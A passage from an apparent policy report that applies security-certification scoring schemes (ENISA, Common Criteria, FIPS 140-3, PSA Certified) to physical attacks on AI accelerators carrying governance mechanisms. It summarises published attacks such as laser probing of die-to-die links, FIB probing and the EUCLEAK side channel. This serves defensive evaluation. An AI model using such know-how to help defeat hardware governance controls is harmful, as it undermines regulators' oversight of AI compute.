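| High | 2 | 4 | 6 | Chip-on-chip assemblies that need a replacement connection board; active mesh; casting compounds that no publicly known method removes easily |

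Effort is low when standard etching, mechanical removal or simple rewiring is enough. It is medium when the attacker runs a relatively high risk of destroying the function they are after. For instance, the attacker may have to cut through a glued interposer board, a small circuit board between two stacked packages, without hitting the chip below. Bond wires, which connect a die to its package, can also be an obstacle. In ENISA's example, the attacker spends more than a week working out by hand how several hundred pins are connected, then turns the result into instructions for a bonding machine.

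High-effort attacks require several experts and rare, custom-made tools. A passive mesh only obstructs the attacker, while an active mesh is wired to the chip, which monitors it for damage. In the chip-on-chip case, the chip cannot work without its neighbour, so an attacker who separates them needs a "wing board" to reconnect them. ENISA tells evaluators to look for ways around this, such as running an external memory at a lower speed.

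If the attacker has to reverse-engineer the package only once, the package adds exploitation points only when the rest of the attack still needs at least specialised equipment. If the attack exposes a key that all devices share, the package usually adds no exploitation points, which leaves it worth two points at most.

### One laser attack, three packages

ENISA illustrates the levels with three invented products. All contain the same vulnerable chip, and in each case a laser pulse lets the attacker bypass an authentication check. Each cell gives the points for identification and then for exploitation:

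| Factor | Bare die or chip-scale package | Package-on-package | Chip-on-chip with fast links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise: proficient | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples: fewer than 10 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Package preparation | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment: specialised | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
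| Total | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Chip withstands attackers with | Basic potential | Enhanced-basic potential | Enhanced-basic potential |

A chip-scale package is barely larger than the die and dissolves easily. In the second product, the attacker removes the upper package, makes an opening in the board beneath it and etches away resin to expose the die, probably losing a few chips in the process. In the third product, glue holds the two chips together, and the fast connections between them are so fine that they are hard to reconnect once the chips are separated. ENISA expects this attacker to destroy many chips while working out a method.

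Under the ban on double counting, the chip in the third case scores 24 and passes only AVA_VAN.3. If the evaluator could instead rate the separation under the ordinary factors, with multiple experts and bespoke equipment in both phases, expertise would rise from 4 points to 13 and equipment from 7 to 11. The total would be 31, and the chip would pass AVA_VAN.5.

Six points can still decide a certificate, because they lift any attack from the moderate band into the high one.

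### The wires inside an AI accelerator

In a typical accelerator, the compute dies sit next to stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The wires between the dies and the stacks run through a silicon interposer, a thin slab beneath them. Some designs instead use bridges, small pieces of silicon that carry the wires only where two dies meet.

*BOLT* (2025) notes that HBM sits in the same package as the processor, while ordinary memory communicates with the processor over exposed wires on the circuit board. Putting the memory in the package therefore removes one easy target. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that researchers have compromised encrypted data on board wires in servers.

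The data on the wires inside the package may not be encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on AI model theft, reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips control which programs may read the HBM but store its contents as plaintext, because encrypting every memory access would slow the chip too much. An attacker who taps the right wires could therefore read model weights directly.

NVIDIA does not promise to stop such an attacker. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope for the chip's protections and sophisticated ones as out of scope. The basic kind includes inserting probe boards, which engineers confusingly also call interposers, into external connections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) also puts the probing of internal connections and HBM out of scope, on the grounds that the dense layers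 of a modern package make an attacker likely to destroy the silicon.

For a governance mechanism, where the secret is stored matters more than the number of wires. On the H100, the factory burns a unique identity key into fuses on the GPU die, and Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor can read it. The key never has to cross the interposer, so an attacker has to get into the compute die to extract it. A licence counter on a separate die would be exposed to attacks on the link between the dies. If the designer stored the counter in a memory chip on the board, the owner could attack it without opening the package.

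### Rating each route into the package

ENISA's list includes neither silicon interposers nor bridges. The glued interposer board in the medium category is a different construction, despite the name. An evaluator would have to argue by comparison, and the same accelerator could then end up at every level:

| Route | Plausible level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring or disturbing the chip from outside | Package not involved | 0 |
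| Laser through the back of a compute die | Low | 0 |
| Cutting down to the interposer or bridge with the dies in place | Medium | 3 |
| Separating the dies and reconnecting them | High | 6 |

The case for six points is strongest for separation. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (Deric, Mitard and colleagues) reports that common interfaces between dies have contacts 35 to 55 micrometres apart and hundreds of wires per millimetre of edge. The chip studied in the paper has 17,280 wires between neighbouring dies. A replacement board would have to reconnect most of these without degrading the fast signals, whereas ENISA's medium example involves only several hundred pins.

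Commercial laboratories already do part of this work. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes an analysis of a memory stack taken from a Blackwell Ultra accelerator, using X-rays, cross-sections and layer-by-layer removal. The analysis can show an attacker how the connections run, but it destroys the stack. An attacker who needs a working chip still has to reassemble it.

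The attacker may not need the memory, however. If the security processor checks a licence before the HBM is in use, a laser attack on that check could work with the memory disconnected. The laboratory would then have to determine whether the chip needs the memory during the operation under attack.

The second route avoids separation. In a flip-chip package, the die lies face down, so its wiring faces the interposer and its back faces the cooler. Removing the cooler and the metal lid exposes bare silicon, which infrared light can pass through. ENISA rates standard ball grid arrays, packages with solder balls underneath, as low effort when the attacker goes in from the more accessible side, which it says is typically the back for flip chips. Some accelerators closely fit that description. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, NVIDIA designed its Rubin CPX as a single die in a conventional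 flip-chip ball grid array, with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

An accelerator with an interposer is far more complicated beneath its compute die, but the back of the die may be just as easy to reach. Gu and colleagues warn that attackers who cut into the package to probe its wiring risk destroying the chip. A developer could cite this warning to ask for at least a medium rating, but a laser aimed at the back of the die doesn't disturb that wiring.

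### Reading a link with a laser

Deric and colleagues tested this route on a programmable chip made of three 16-nanometre dies on a silicon interposer. They took off the heatsink, prised the lid loose with a chisel and wiped away the thermal paste with alcohol. They assume an attacker who owns the device, rents a laser microscope from a failure-analysis laboratory and buys everything else off the shelf.

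The laser reads the transistors that drive the interposer wires. These are in the dies, so the beam does not touch the interposer. The light a transistor reflects changes slightly with its voltage, so the attacker can point the beam at one driver and record its signal. Drivers for long wires between dies must be larger than ordinary transistors, which makes them easier to find and read. After 100 repeated measurements, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 34 for a link driver and 12 for an ordinary register on the same chip. The team started with an unknown chip and located the drivers within a couple of hours. A silicon bridge would offer little extra protection, because its wires also need drivers in the dies.

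Stealing a secret from an accelerator would be harder than reading the signals in this experiment. The team generated the test signals themselves and found their way around the chip by switching on circuits they had placed there, which an accelerator's owner could not do as freely. The attack also needs the same signal repeated many times, and *Electrons vs. Photons* (2023) notes that attackers cannot always force a circuit to do this. Cooling an accelerator is a further problem while a microscope sits above it, although an attacker interested only in the start-up sequence could run the chip briefly. The drivers for data leaving the HBM are at the bottom of the memory stack, where a laser from above could hardly reach them.

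A hypothetical rating shows what is at stake. Suppose a separate security die sends a secret key, unique to each accelerator, to the compute die at every start-up, and an attacker reads it from the link drivers:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one month: 3 | Less than one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
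| Access to samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Package preparation | Low: 0 | Low: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Total | 15 | 13 |

The sum is 28, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4. If the evaluator decides that a rented microscope counts only as specialised equipment, the sum falls to 24 and the chip passes only AVA_VAN.3. If the evaluator rates the package as medium effort, the sum rises to 31 and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5.

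Some attacks might not require removing the lid. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated a package in which a radio die picks up electromagnetic signals from the die next to it, and found that these signals carried information about the neighbouring die's activity. Their target was a small circuit with an 8-bit key in an old 130-nanometre technology, and the attacker had to control a die with an antenna or similar structure. Few conclusions carry over to current accelerators, but a package does not protect against an attacker who already controls something inside it.

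### Sensors in the package

A developer could try to detect the attack instead. ENISA gives an active mesh the full six points because the chip monitors it for damage, and a sensor watching the interposer might earn a similar rating. Deric and colleagues tested a sensor that times signals travelling along a wire, since a laser warms the spot it hits and slows the signal. The laser increased the delay by at most 0.8 picoseconds, and a weaker beam would increase it less. They concluded that the sensor could not reliably tell an attack from ordinary temperature changes.

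In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) had more success with a different method and kind of tampering. One die sends disturbances through the shared power supply and measures the response, which depends on the circuits and wiring around the die. On a programmable chip with HBM, this method could distinguish a design with 129 connections across the interposer from one with 133. The team imitated tampering by changing which wires the design used, and never cut or probed the interposer. The method also needs reference measurements from an untouched device. It might detect a rewired interposer, but nothing in the experiment suggests it would detect a laser.

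*An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) proposes putting the security circuits in the interposer, where they would monitor every die mounted on it. A developer who did this would almost certainly have to include the interposer in the target of evaluation, and the laboratory would have to attack it as a security function.

### What encrypting the link changes

Deric and colleagues propose a lightweight defence against the laser. The sending die combines each piece of data with fresh random bits and transmits those bits alongside the result, so that the receiving die can recover the data. Because the wires carry different values each time, averaging repeated measurements doesn't reveal the data. This is weaker than encryption with a secret key, because anyone who can record the combined data and the random bits together in a single pass can recover the original.

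With proper encryption, reading the wires yields only ciphertext, so the attacker has to find the link key inside one of the dies. In the hypothetical attack above, finding it might take more than a month and require critical design information, since the key could be anywhere among ordinary, smaller transistors. Time would earn 5 points instead of 3 and knowledge 6 instead of 2, for a total of 34 even if the package added no difficulty. If the design leaked, the total would drop back to 28. Each accelerator also needs its own link key, because otherwise, after one key was extracted, every later attack would only require reading the wires.

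For many governance mechanisms, altered messages are a greater danger than exposed ones, and encryption alone does not prevent alteration. A meter reading need not be secret, but the chip's owner may want to replace it with a lower one. Authentication adds a cryptographic check value to each message so that the receiver can detect any change, and a message counter exposes old messages that are sent again. Nertney explains that the H100 does both for traffic entering and leaving the GPU. According to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026), the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, though this may not include the wires inside each package.

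Licences and meter readings are tiny compared with model weights, so a designer could protect the link that carries them and leave HBM traffic unencrypted. This could avoid the overhead that rules out encrypting HBM.

Authentication does not hinder an attacker who only wants to separate the dies to reach one of them with a laser. If the wing board passes the original messages between the original dies, every check succeeds. ENISA's third example would therefore stay at 24 points unless the dies could detect the detour, for instance by the delay it adds. If the chip checks its neighbours, ENISA includes circumventing those checks in the evaluation. The evaluator can presumably rate that work under the ordinary factors, where the six-point limit does not apply.

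### A method still in development

ENISA describes its package ratings as guidelines. It says that methods for preparing packages, and for judging how hard the preparation is, are less mature than those for side-channel and fault attacks, and it expects to revise the rules if needed. The annex on package removal dates from June 2020 or earlier, as it was already in that month's version of the text that ENISA later adopted. An evaluator who is unsure about a package should consult outside specialists, such as universities, and the developer has to supply information about unusual materials.

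Countries have not agreed on which removal methods count as standard, so each certification body decides case by case. The categories also overlap, since ENISA lists dies that an attacker must separate and reconnect under both medium and high effort. The difference seems to depend on how much one die relies on the other. A certification body that considers removing an accelerator's lid routine would give the laser attack on the link 28 points. One that sees a serious risk of destroying the chip would give it 31 and could certify the same product at AVA_VAN.5.

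## Other schemes and how their scores differ

The accelerator in the last example passes at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 depending on how a certification body treats lid removal. The choice of rating table can matter as much. The Common Criteria have a general table and one for devices in protective enclosures, which give different points for the same work. Some schemes for connected devices use the smartcard points but set their own pass marks. The main American standard for cryptographic hardware doesn't score attacks.

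### The general Common Criteria table

Evaluators use the general table in the CEM for products that have no table of their own. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) lists these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; up to one week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to one month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
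| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The table has no separate columns for identification and exploitation. The evaluator rates the time for devising and carrying out the attack as one period, so the total doesn't show how much of the work an attacker would have to repeat on the next device.

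Time can contribute 19 of the 57 available points, and its score keeps rising with the length of the attack up to six months. If a layman with standard equipment and unlimited access needs more than six months, the attack scores 19 and the product passes AVA_VAN.3. The same attack would also score at most 19 in the smartcard table, where 19 is only enough for AVA_VAN.2.

The window of opportunity covers the access and the number of samples an attacker needs. It is "easy" if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "difficult" if it takes at least a month or at least 100 samples. "None" means the attacker cannot get enough access. For example, guards may patrol so often that nobody could work on the device unnoticed for the two weeks the attack takes. Under the Common Criteria, this reasoning does not apply if the product's physical environment is unknown.

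| Total points | Attack potential needed for the attack | Highest AVA_VAN level passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 5 |

The labels here describe the attacker who can break the product, whereas those in the smartcard table describe the attackers it withstands. In Common Criteria's example, a 21-point attack succeeds and counts as "high", so the product withstands only attackers with moderate potential and fails AVA_VAN.5. Comparing AVA_VAN levels avoids confusing the two.

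The Common Criteria call the values "not mathematically proven" and allow certification bodies to adjust them for particular technologies. Evaluators may also choose values between two levels. Motivation is part of the definition of attack potential but adds no points, so a hobbyist and a company with much to gain get the same score if they would need the same time, skill and tools.

### The table for devices in security boxes

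Some products keep ordinary circuit boards inside an enclosure with sensors. Examples are payment terminals, the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, and hardware security modules, which store keys for banks and data centres. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) contains a separate table for them, with the sum of the two phases in the last column:

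| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | More than one month | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Multiple expert | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
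| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Samples (before multiplying) | Non-functional | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
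| | Moderate | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Difficult | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| | None | * | * | * |

An asterisk again means the attack is not possible in practice. A product needs at least 14 points to withstand attackers with basic potential, 16 for enhanced-basic, 25 for moderate and 35 for high.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), on which ENISA's text is based, explains why the table has two phases. The Common Criteria dropped the distinction between phases in version 3.1, but users of certificates for these devices needed it for the same reason card issuers did. The tables come from earlier ones for payment terminals.

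The points for samples reflect that origin. A fully operational terminal holds real keys and works in a live payment network, so it gets more points than one with test keys or one without its final software. If an attacker needs several samples of one type, the evaluator multiplies the points by 1.5 for two, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten.

ENISA counts time in working hours, with 40 to a week and 180 to a month. If a machine runs unattended, only a third of its running time counts.

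#### Getting through the enclosure

A smartcard evaluator can add at most six points for a chip's package. With the security-box table, the evaluator rates the work of opening the enclosure under the ordinary factors instead of adding a fixed bonus, so a very difficult enclosure can add more than six points.

ENISA lists many ways to break into a protected device. An attacker can loosen seals with hot air, drill out special screws, or mill away the resin around the electronics. In what ENISA calls "brain surgery", the attacker cuts away material by hand and stops just before reaching a sensor. A mesh of fine conductors may detect cutting, but an attacker might push a needle between two conductors or short-circuit the connector that links the mesh to the board. The list also includes a precisely aimed explosive charge that disables the erasing circuit before it can react.

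As with smartcards, the attack counts only if it reaches an asset, such as a key. The developer of a governance mechanism would therefore need to list its meter readings and licence state as assets, as well as its keys.

The table is less suited to attacks on the chips themselves. ENISA rates every FIB as specialised here, while the smartcard table rates high-end models as bespoke. X-ray machines that produce three-dimensional images are bespoke in this table, but ENISA lists them as specialised for smartcards.

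#### Guards, cameras and inspections

The security-box table counts samples separately, so its window-of-opportunity factor covers only access and the risk of detection. Access is "unlimited" if nobody could catch the attacker. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than an hour, "moderate" if it needs less than a day, and "difficult" if it needs a week or more. ENISA does not say how to rate access of two to six days.

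This factor suits equipment that someone other than the attacker watches. The owner of an accelerator normally has unlimited access, which earns no points. A regulator could change that with cameras, seals on the racks or surprise inspections. But the owner could devise the attack elsewhere on other chips of the same model, so surveillance would add at most five points, all in the exploitation phase.

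The effect is much greater if the attack takes longer than the owner can hide it. Suppose inspectors examine every accelerator each week, can recognise a substitute, and would notice traces of an unfinished attack. An attack that takes two weeks per chip would then have no window of opportunity, and the evaluator would treat it as impossible. That rating would hold only while the inspections continued, so it would no longer apply if the owner expelled the inspectors, even though the hardware was the same.

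### FIPS 140-3 and its required protections

The American and Canadian governments use FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. The standard adopts the requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Laboratories check whether a module has the protections required at one of four levels, and do not add up an attacker's time, skill and equipment.

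For physical security, level 1 requires little more than production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or hard coating, and the module must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door.

Level 4 normally requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, including by cutting, drilling, milling, burning or dissolving. If the envelope detects an attack, the module must immediately erase all unprotected secrets. The detection circuit must keep working as long as the module holds such secrets, so it usually needs a battery. The module must also react to abnormal voltages and temperatures and resist fault injection. A single-chip module can instead have a hard, opaque coating whose removal is likely to destroy the chip.

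FIPS levels give a regulator a clear list of features to demand, but no estimate of how hard those features are to defeat. Two meshes could both meet level 4 even if one takes a day to bypass and the other several months. The levels therefore have no fixed equivalents on the AVA_VAN scale.

An envelope would also be easier to build around a small security module than around a whole accelerator, which needs fast connections and powerful cooling. Erasing keys helps only if the accelerator cannot work without them. If it could keep computing after its metering key was erased, the owner would have a reason to trigger the alarm.

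### PSA Certified and SESIP

PSA Certified is a scheme for the chips in connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. It tests the root of trust, the part of a chip that the rest of the device relies on for security. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) uses the smartcard points but leaves out some categories, including open samples. Each level has its own limit:

| PSA Certified level | The device must resist attacks scoring | Corresponding AVA_VAN level |
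|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 15 | 2 |
| 3 | Up to 20 | 3 |
| 4 | Up to 24 | 4 |

The last column compares only the scores, because PSA Certified gives laboratories a fixed amount of time and differs from a Common Criteria evaluation in other ways. No PSA level requires the 31 points that a smartcard needs for AVA_VAN.5.

An attack's score depends heavily on whether it reveals a "class secret", a secret that all devices of one type share. In one of GlobalPlatform's examples, an expert uses a voltage or electromagnetic glitch to make a chip accept unsigned firmware. Devising this attack scores 11 points. If it exposes a class secret, a layman can load malicious firmware on any other device within an hour, which adds only two points. The total is 13, so even a level 2 device must resist the attack. If each device has to be glitched separately, exploitation adds nine points and the total is 20,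 so only level 3 and 4 devices must resist it.

GlobalPlatform assumes that the attacker can already run their own code in the less protected part of the chip, and gives no points for doing so. This would be a sensible assumption for accelerators, whose owners routinely run their own software. In another example, an attacker probes the connection to a separate memory chip. This attack scores 21, so a level 3 device need not resist it, and a licence counter stored in such a memory chip could be exposed.

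Most PSA certifications now follow SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms. SESIP adapts Common Criteria methods to connected devices and lets developers reuse the results for one component when they certify a larger product. It treats resistance to physical attackers as a separate security claim, so a buyer worried about physical attacks has to check whether the developer made this claim and which part of the chip it covers.

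### One attack under three tables

Another GlobalPlatform example is an invasive attack that scores 30 points. An expert mills away the material over a chip and places a probe on an internal connection to read secrets from the chip's memory. Devising the attack takes more than a month and more than ten samples, and repeating it takes up to a week.

To rate it in the other tables, suppose that devising the attack takes six weeks and twelve samples. Eleven of these are non-functional and serve for practice, and one is a functional sample that proves the method works. The attacker owns the devices and nobody is watching. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for identification and the second for exploitation:

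| Factor | CEM | Smartcard table | Security-box table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 5 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | Part of the window | 1 + 0 | 7 + 4 |
| Window of opportunity: unlimited | 0 | No such factor | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment: bespoke | 7 | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Highest AVA_VAN level passed | 4 | 4 | 5 |

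The equipment counts as bespoke in all three tables because milling and probing need clearly different specialised test benches. In the security-box table, the eleven practice samples add 1 × 5 points and the functional sample adds 2. Exploitation requires one fully operational device, which adds 4.

The CEM and the smartcard table give the same AVA_VAN level, although the CEM rates the attack "high" and the smartcard table rates the chip as resistant to "moderate" attackers. The security-box table gives a higher level because samples earn 11 points there and only one in the smartcard table. Those 11 points make sense for payment terminals with live keys. But a data-centre owner already has many operational accelerators, and without the points for samples the total would be 24, enough only for AVA_VAN.3.

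Small changes to the attack affect the tables differently. Each cell gives the total and the highest AVA_VAN level passed:

| Change | CEM | Smartcard table | Security-box table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (level 4) | 30 (level 4) | 35 (level 5) |
| Devising the attack takes three months | 26 (level 5) | 30 (level 4) | 35 (level 5) |
| A high-end FIB replaces the mill and probe | 20 (level 4) | 30 (level 4) | 31 (level 4) |
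| All devices share the extracted key | 20 (level 4) | 16 (level 2) | 19 (level 3) |
| The attacker needs a week at a guarded site | 24 (level 4) | 30 (level 4) | 40 (level 5) |

The shared key is the most important case for a governance mechanism. The smartcard total drops by 14 points because exploitation no longer counts, and the security-box total drops by 16 if the evaluator applies the same rule. The CEM total stays the same because six weeks and seven weeks fall into the same time category. A regulator who relied on the CEM score could not tell a chip with its own key from one that shares its key with thousands of others.

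As the last row shows, the attack is harder to carry out if a regulator guards the site, but the score stays at 30 because the smartcard table has no factor for guarding.

### Why the smartcard table is used for other devices

GlobalPlatform has doubts about the table it borrowed, and O'Donoghue (2026) lists the table's problems on behalf of the organisation's group of attack experts in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. Smartcards often protect shared keys, so losing one key can be catastrophic for a whole class of cards. Many other chips have unique keys, so extracting one breaks only one device. For these chips, the danger is an attack that scales, for example because the attacker finds an easy way to extract the keys from all the other devices.

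The smartcard table gives little weight to how well an attack scales, because the exploitation score covers attacking only one more copy of the target. If repeating an attack takes a week per chip, an attacker with one test bench would need nearly 200 years for 10,000 accelerators. A script that takes minutes per chip and works over a network could reach all of them quickly. The table gives these two attack times scores that differ by only four points.

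O'Donoghue also objects to the table's focus on physical attacks, which reflects the simplicity of smartcard software. Remote attacks are usually a greater concern for connected devices, and developers can often release updates to fix the flaws these attacks exploit. The objection is weaker for governance mechanisms, because the most likely attacker has the chip in their own building and an update cannot repair a weakness in the circuit itself. But accelerators run far more complex software than smartcards, and an owner will attack the software first if that is easier.

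The ratings also understate the difficulty of attacks that combine several flaws. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor that needed four vulnerabilities, each worth six to eight points in identification. Evaluators must not add these scores together, because they rate each factor once for the whole attack. If an expert with standard equipment finds one flaw in a week, identification scores 8 points. Finding four such flaws in four weeks scores 9. The rule prevents double counting, but developers get almost no credit for layers of protection that force an attacker to find four flaws instead of one.

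O'Donoghue explains that people still use the table, even for products it was never meant for, because few other methods are established and accepted. GlobalPlatform reserves the right to change the points for PSA Certified if they prove unsuitable. Its experts are also working on ratings for software attacks that would depend on the attacker's knowledge of the product, the time available and the quality of the tools. They list AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long such attacks take.

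None of these schemes would replace the smartcard table for rating an attack with a laser or a FIB. The CEM has no detailed list of chip-analysis tools, the security-box table was made for larger devices, and FIPS 140-3 has no effort score. A regulator rating physical attacks on an accelerator would do best to start with the smartcard table and separately assess how many chips an attacker could break and whether anyone would notice.

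## What attacks on real chips show about the scores

An attack-potential score estimates how much effort an attacker will need, so published attacks on real chips are a way to check it. Many accounts leave out the working time or the price of the tools. Three give enough detail to compare with the table: Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip in 2010, EUCLEAK in 2024 and TEE.fail in 2025. The scores below are this report's own estimates from the reported facts, and no evaluation laboratory has confirmed them.

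### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip

Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, ran a small company that analysed chips. At the Black Hat security conference in February 2010, he showed how he had read the secrets from a chip in Infineon's SLE 66 family. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, chips of this design were in satellite television equipment, the Xbox 360 games console and Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which guard a computer's encryption keys.

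BSI (2008), the German certification body, had certified seven chips of the family at EAL5 with AVA_VLA.4, an older level that also required resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The TPM had a weaker certificate, at EAL4+ with a rating of "moderate", which Infineon (2009) announced two months before the talk. Infineon also said that a British government agency considered the TPM suitable for data classified RESTRICTED.

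An active mesh covers the chip. Tarnovsky bridged the mesh's circuits with a focused ion beam (FIB), opened holes three micrometres wide and placed a needle on the wires that carry instructions to the processor. The instructions on these wires are unencrypted because the processor cannot run encrypted ones.

*Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (Route Fifty, 2010) says the work took six months, while *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) says it took about nine. The press reports mention no helpers. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and broke many of them. Microscope time cost $350 an hour, and he estimated the whole project would cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had the method, he needed six or seven hours per chip.

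This gives the following estimate:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than four months: 6 | Less than one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 100: 2 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Total | 18 | 13 |

The total is 31 points, exactly the threshold for AVA_VAN.5, but several entries are debatable. The number of chips is a guess, and if it were below 30, the total would fall to 30 points. The equipment rating affects the total more. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* gives a retail price of about $70,000 for the microscope, which would make it specialised. But the attack also needed a probing station, and the two together can count as bespoke. An evaluator who considered them too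 similar to count as bespoke would get a total of about 27. One who thought the attack needed experts in two separate fields, such as circuit editing and software analysis, would get 35.

Infineon's response fits a score in this range. The company told CBS News that it had known of this type of attack when it tested the chips, and that independent tests had shown it would take a very high level of skill. Under the Common Criteria, this is a residual vulnerability, meaning a known attack that scores above the required level. The TPM's "moderate" certificate corresponds to only 25 points today, so it would remain valid even if the attack scored 27, the lower estimate. The table describes this attack reasonably well.

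A mesh protects only the side of the chip it covers, usually the front. In *Breaking and Entering through the Silicon* (2013), Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues, including Tarnovsky, used a FIB to attack working security chips from the back. They argued that modern chips had no protection there, and that a growing market in surplus laboratory equipment was making invasive work cheaper. An attacker working from the back does not have to map the mesh, so a chip whose high time rating depends on its mesh could lose those points.

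Invasive attacks offer almost unlimited access to a chip's contents but leave evidence of tampering or destroy the device, according to *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a University of Cambridge overview. An inspector could look for that evidence on an accelerator, though the next attack would leave much less of it.

### EUCLEAK, a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

EUCLEAK is a side-channel attack on Infineon's implementation of ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and uses it to compute two values, r and s. The second value is

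s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and compute the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The chip therefore has to hide k at every step, including when it calculates the inverse, k⁻¹. Infineon's software library calculated the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. The library first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but this number was so short that an attacker could try every possible value.

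Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found the flaw by recording electromagnetic radiation from the chip. His target was the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites, which contains an Infineon SLE78 chip. The YubiKey's user cannot choose or read the private key, so he first practised on a smartcard that has a similar chip and is made by another company, Feitian. He bought this cheap card in a shop and could load keys of his own choice onto it, which in effect gave him a sample with known secrets.

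Roche could also have the card verify signatures, which he could not do with the YubiKey. Verification involves no secrets, so developers sometimes reduce the protections there to save time. Roche used verification to study how the library computed inverses, then applied what he learned to the secret calculation.

The project took two years, with long pauses. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000 for the YubiKey measurements, but he is confident that the cheaper oscilloscope would have been enough. An attacker has to open the YubiKey's plastic case, but not the chip's package, and then take measurements for a few minutes. The computation took about 24 hours, and Roche expects that further engineering would cut it to less than one. The attacker then has the private key and can clone the device for one of its user's accounts.

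By Roche's count, the vulnerable code had gone through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. Certification bodies had also approved just under 30 updates to existing certificates.

Identification scores about 14 points on the smartcard table: 6 for more than four months, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Exploitation adds 9: 3 for less than a day, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for the equipment. The total of 23 is eight points short of AVA_VAN.5. If the evaluator rated the cheaper equipment as standard, the total would be 19.

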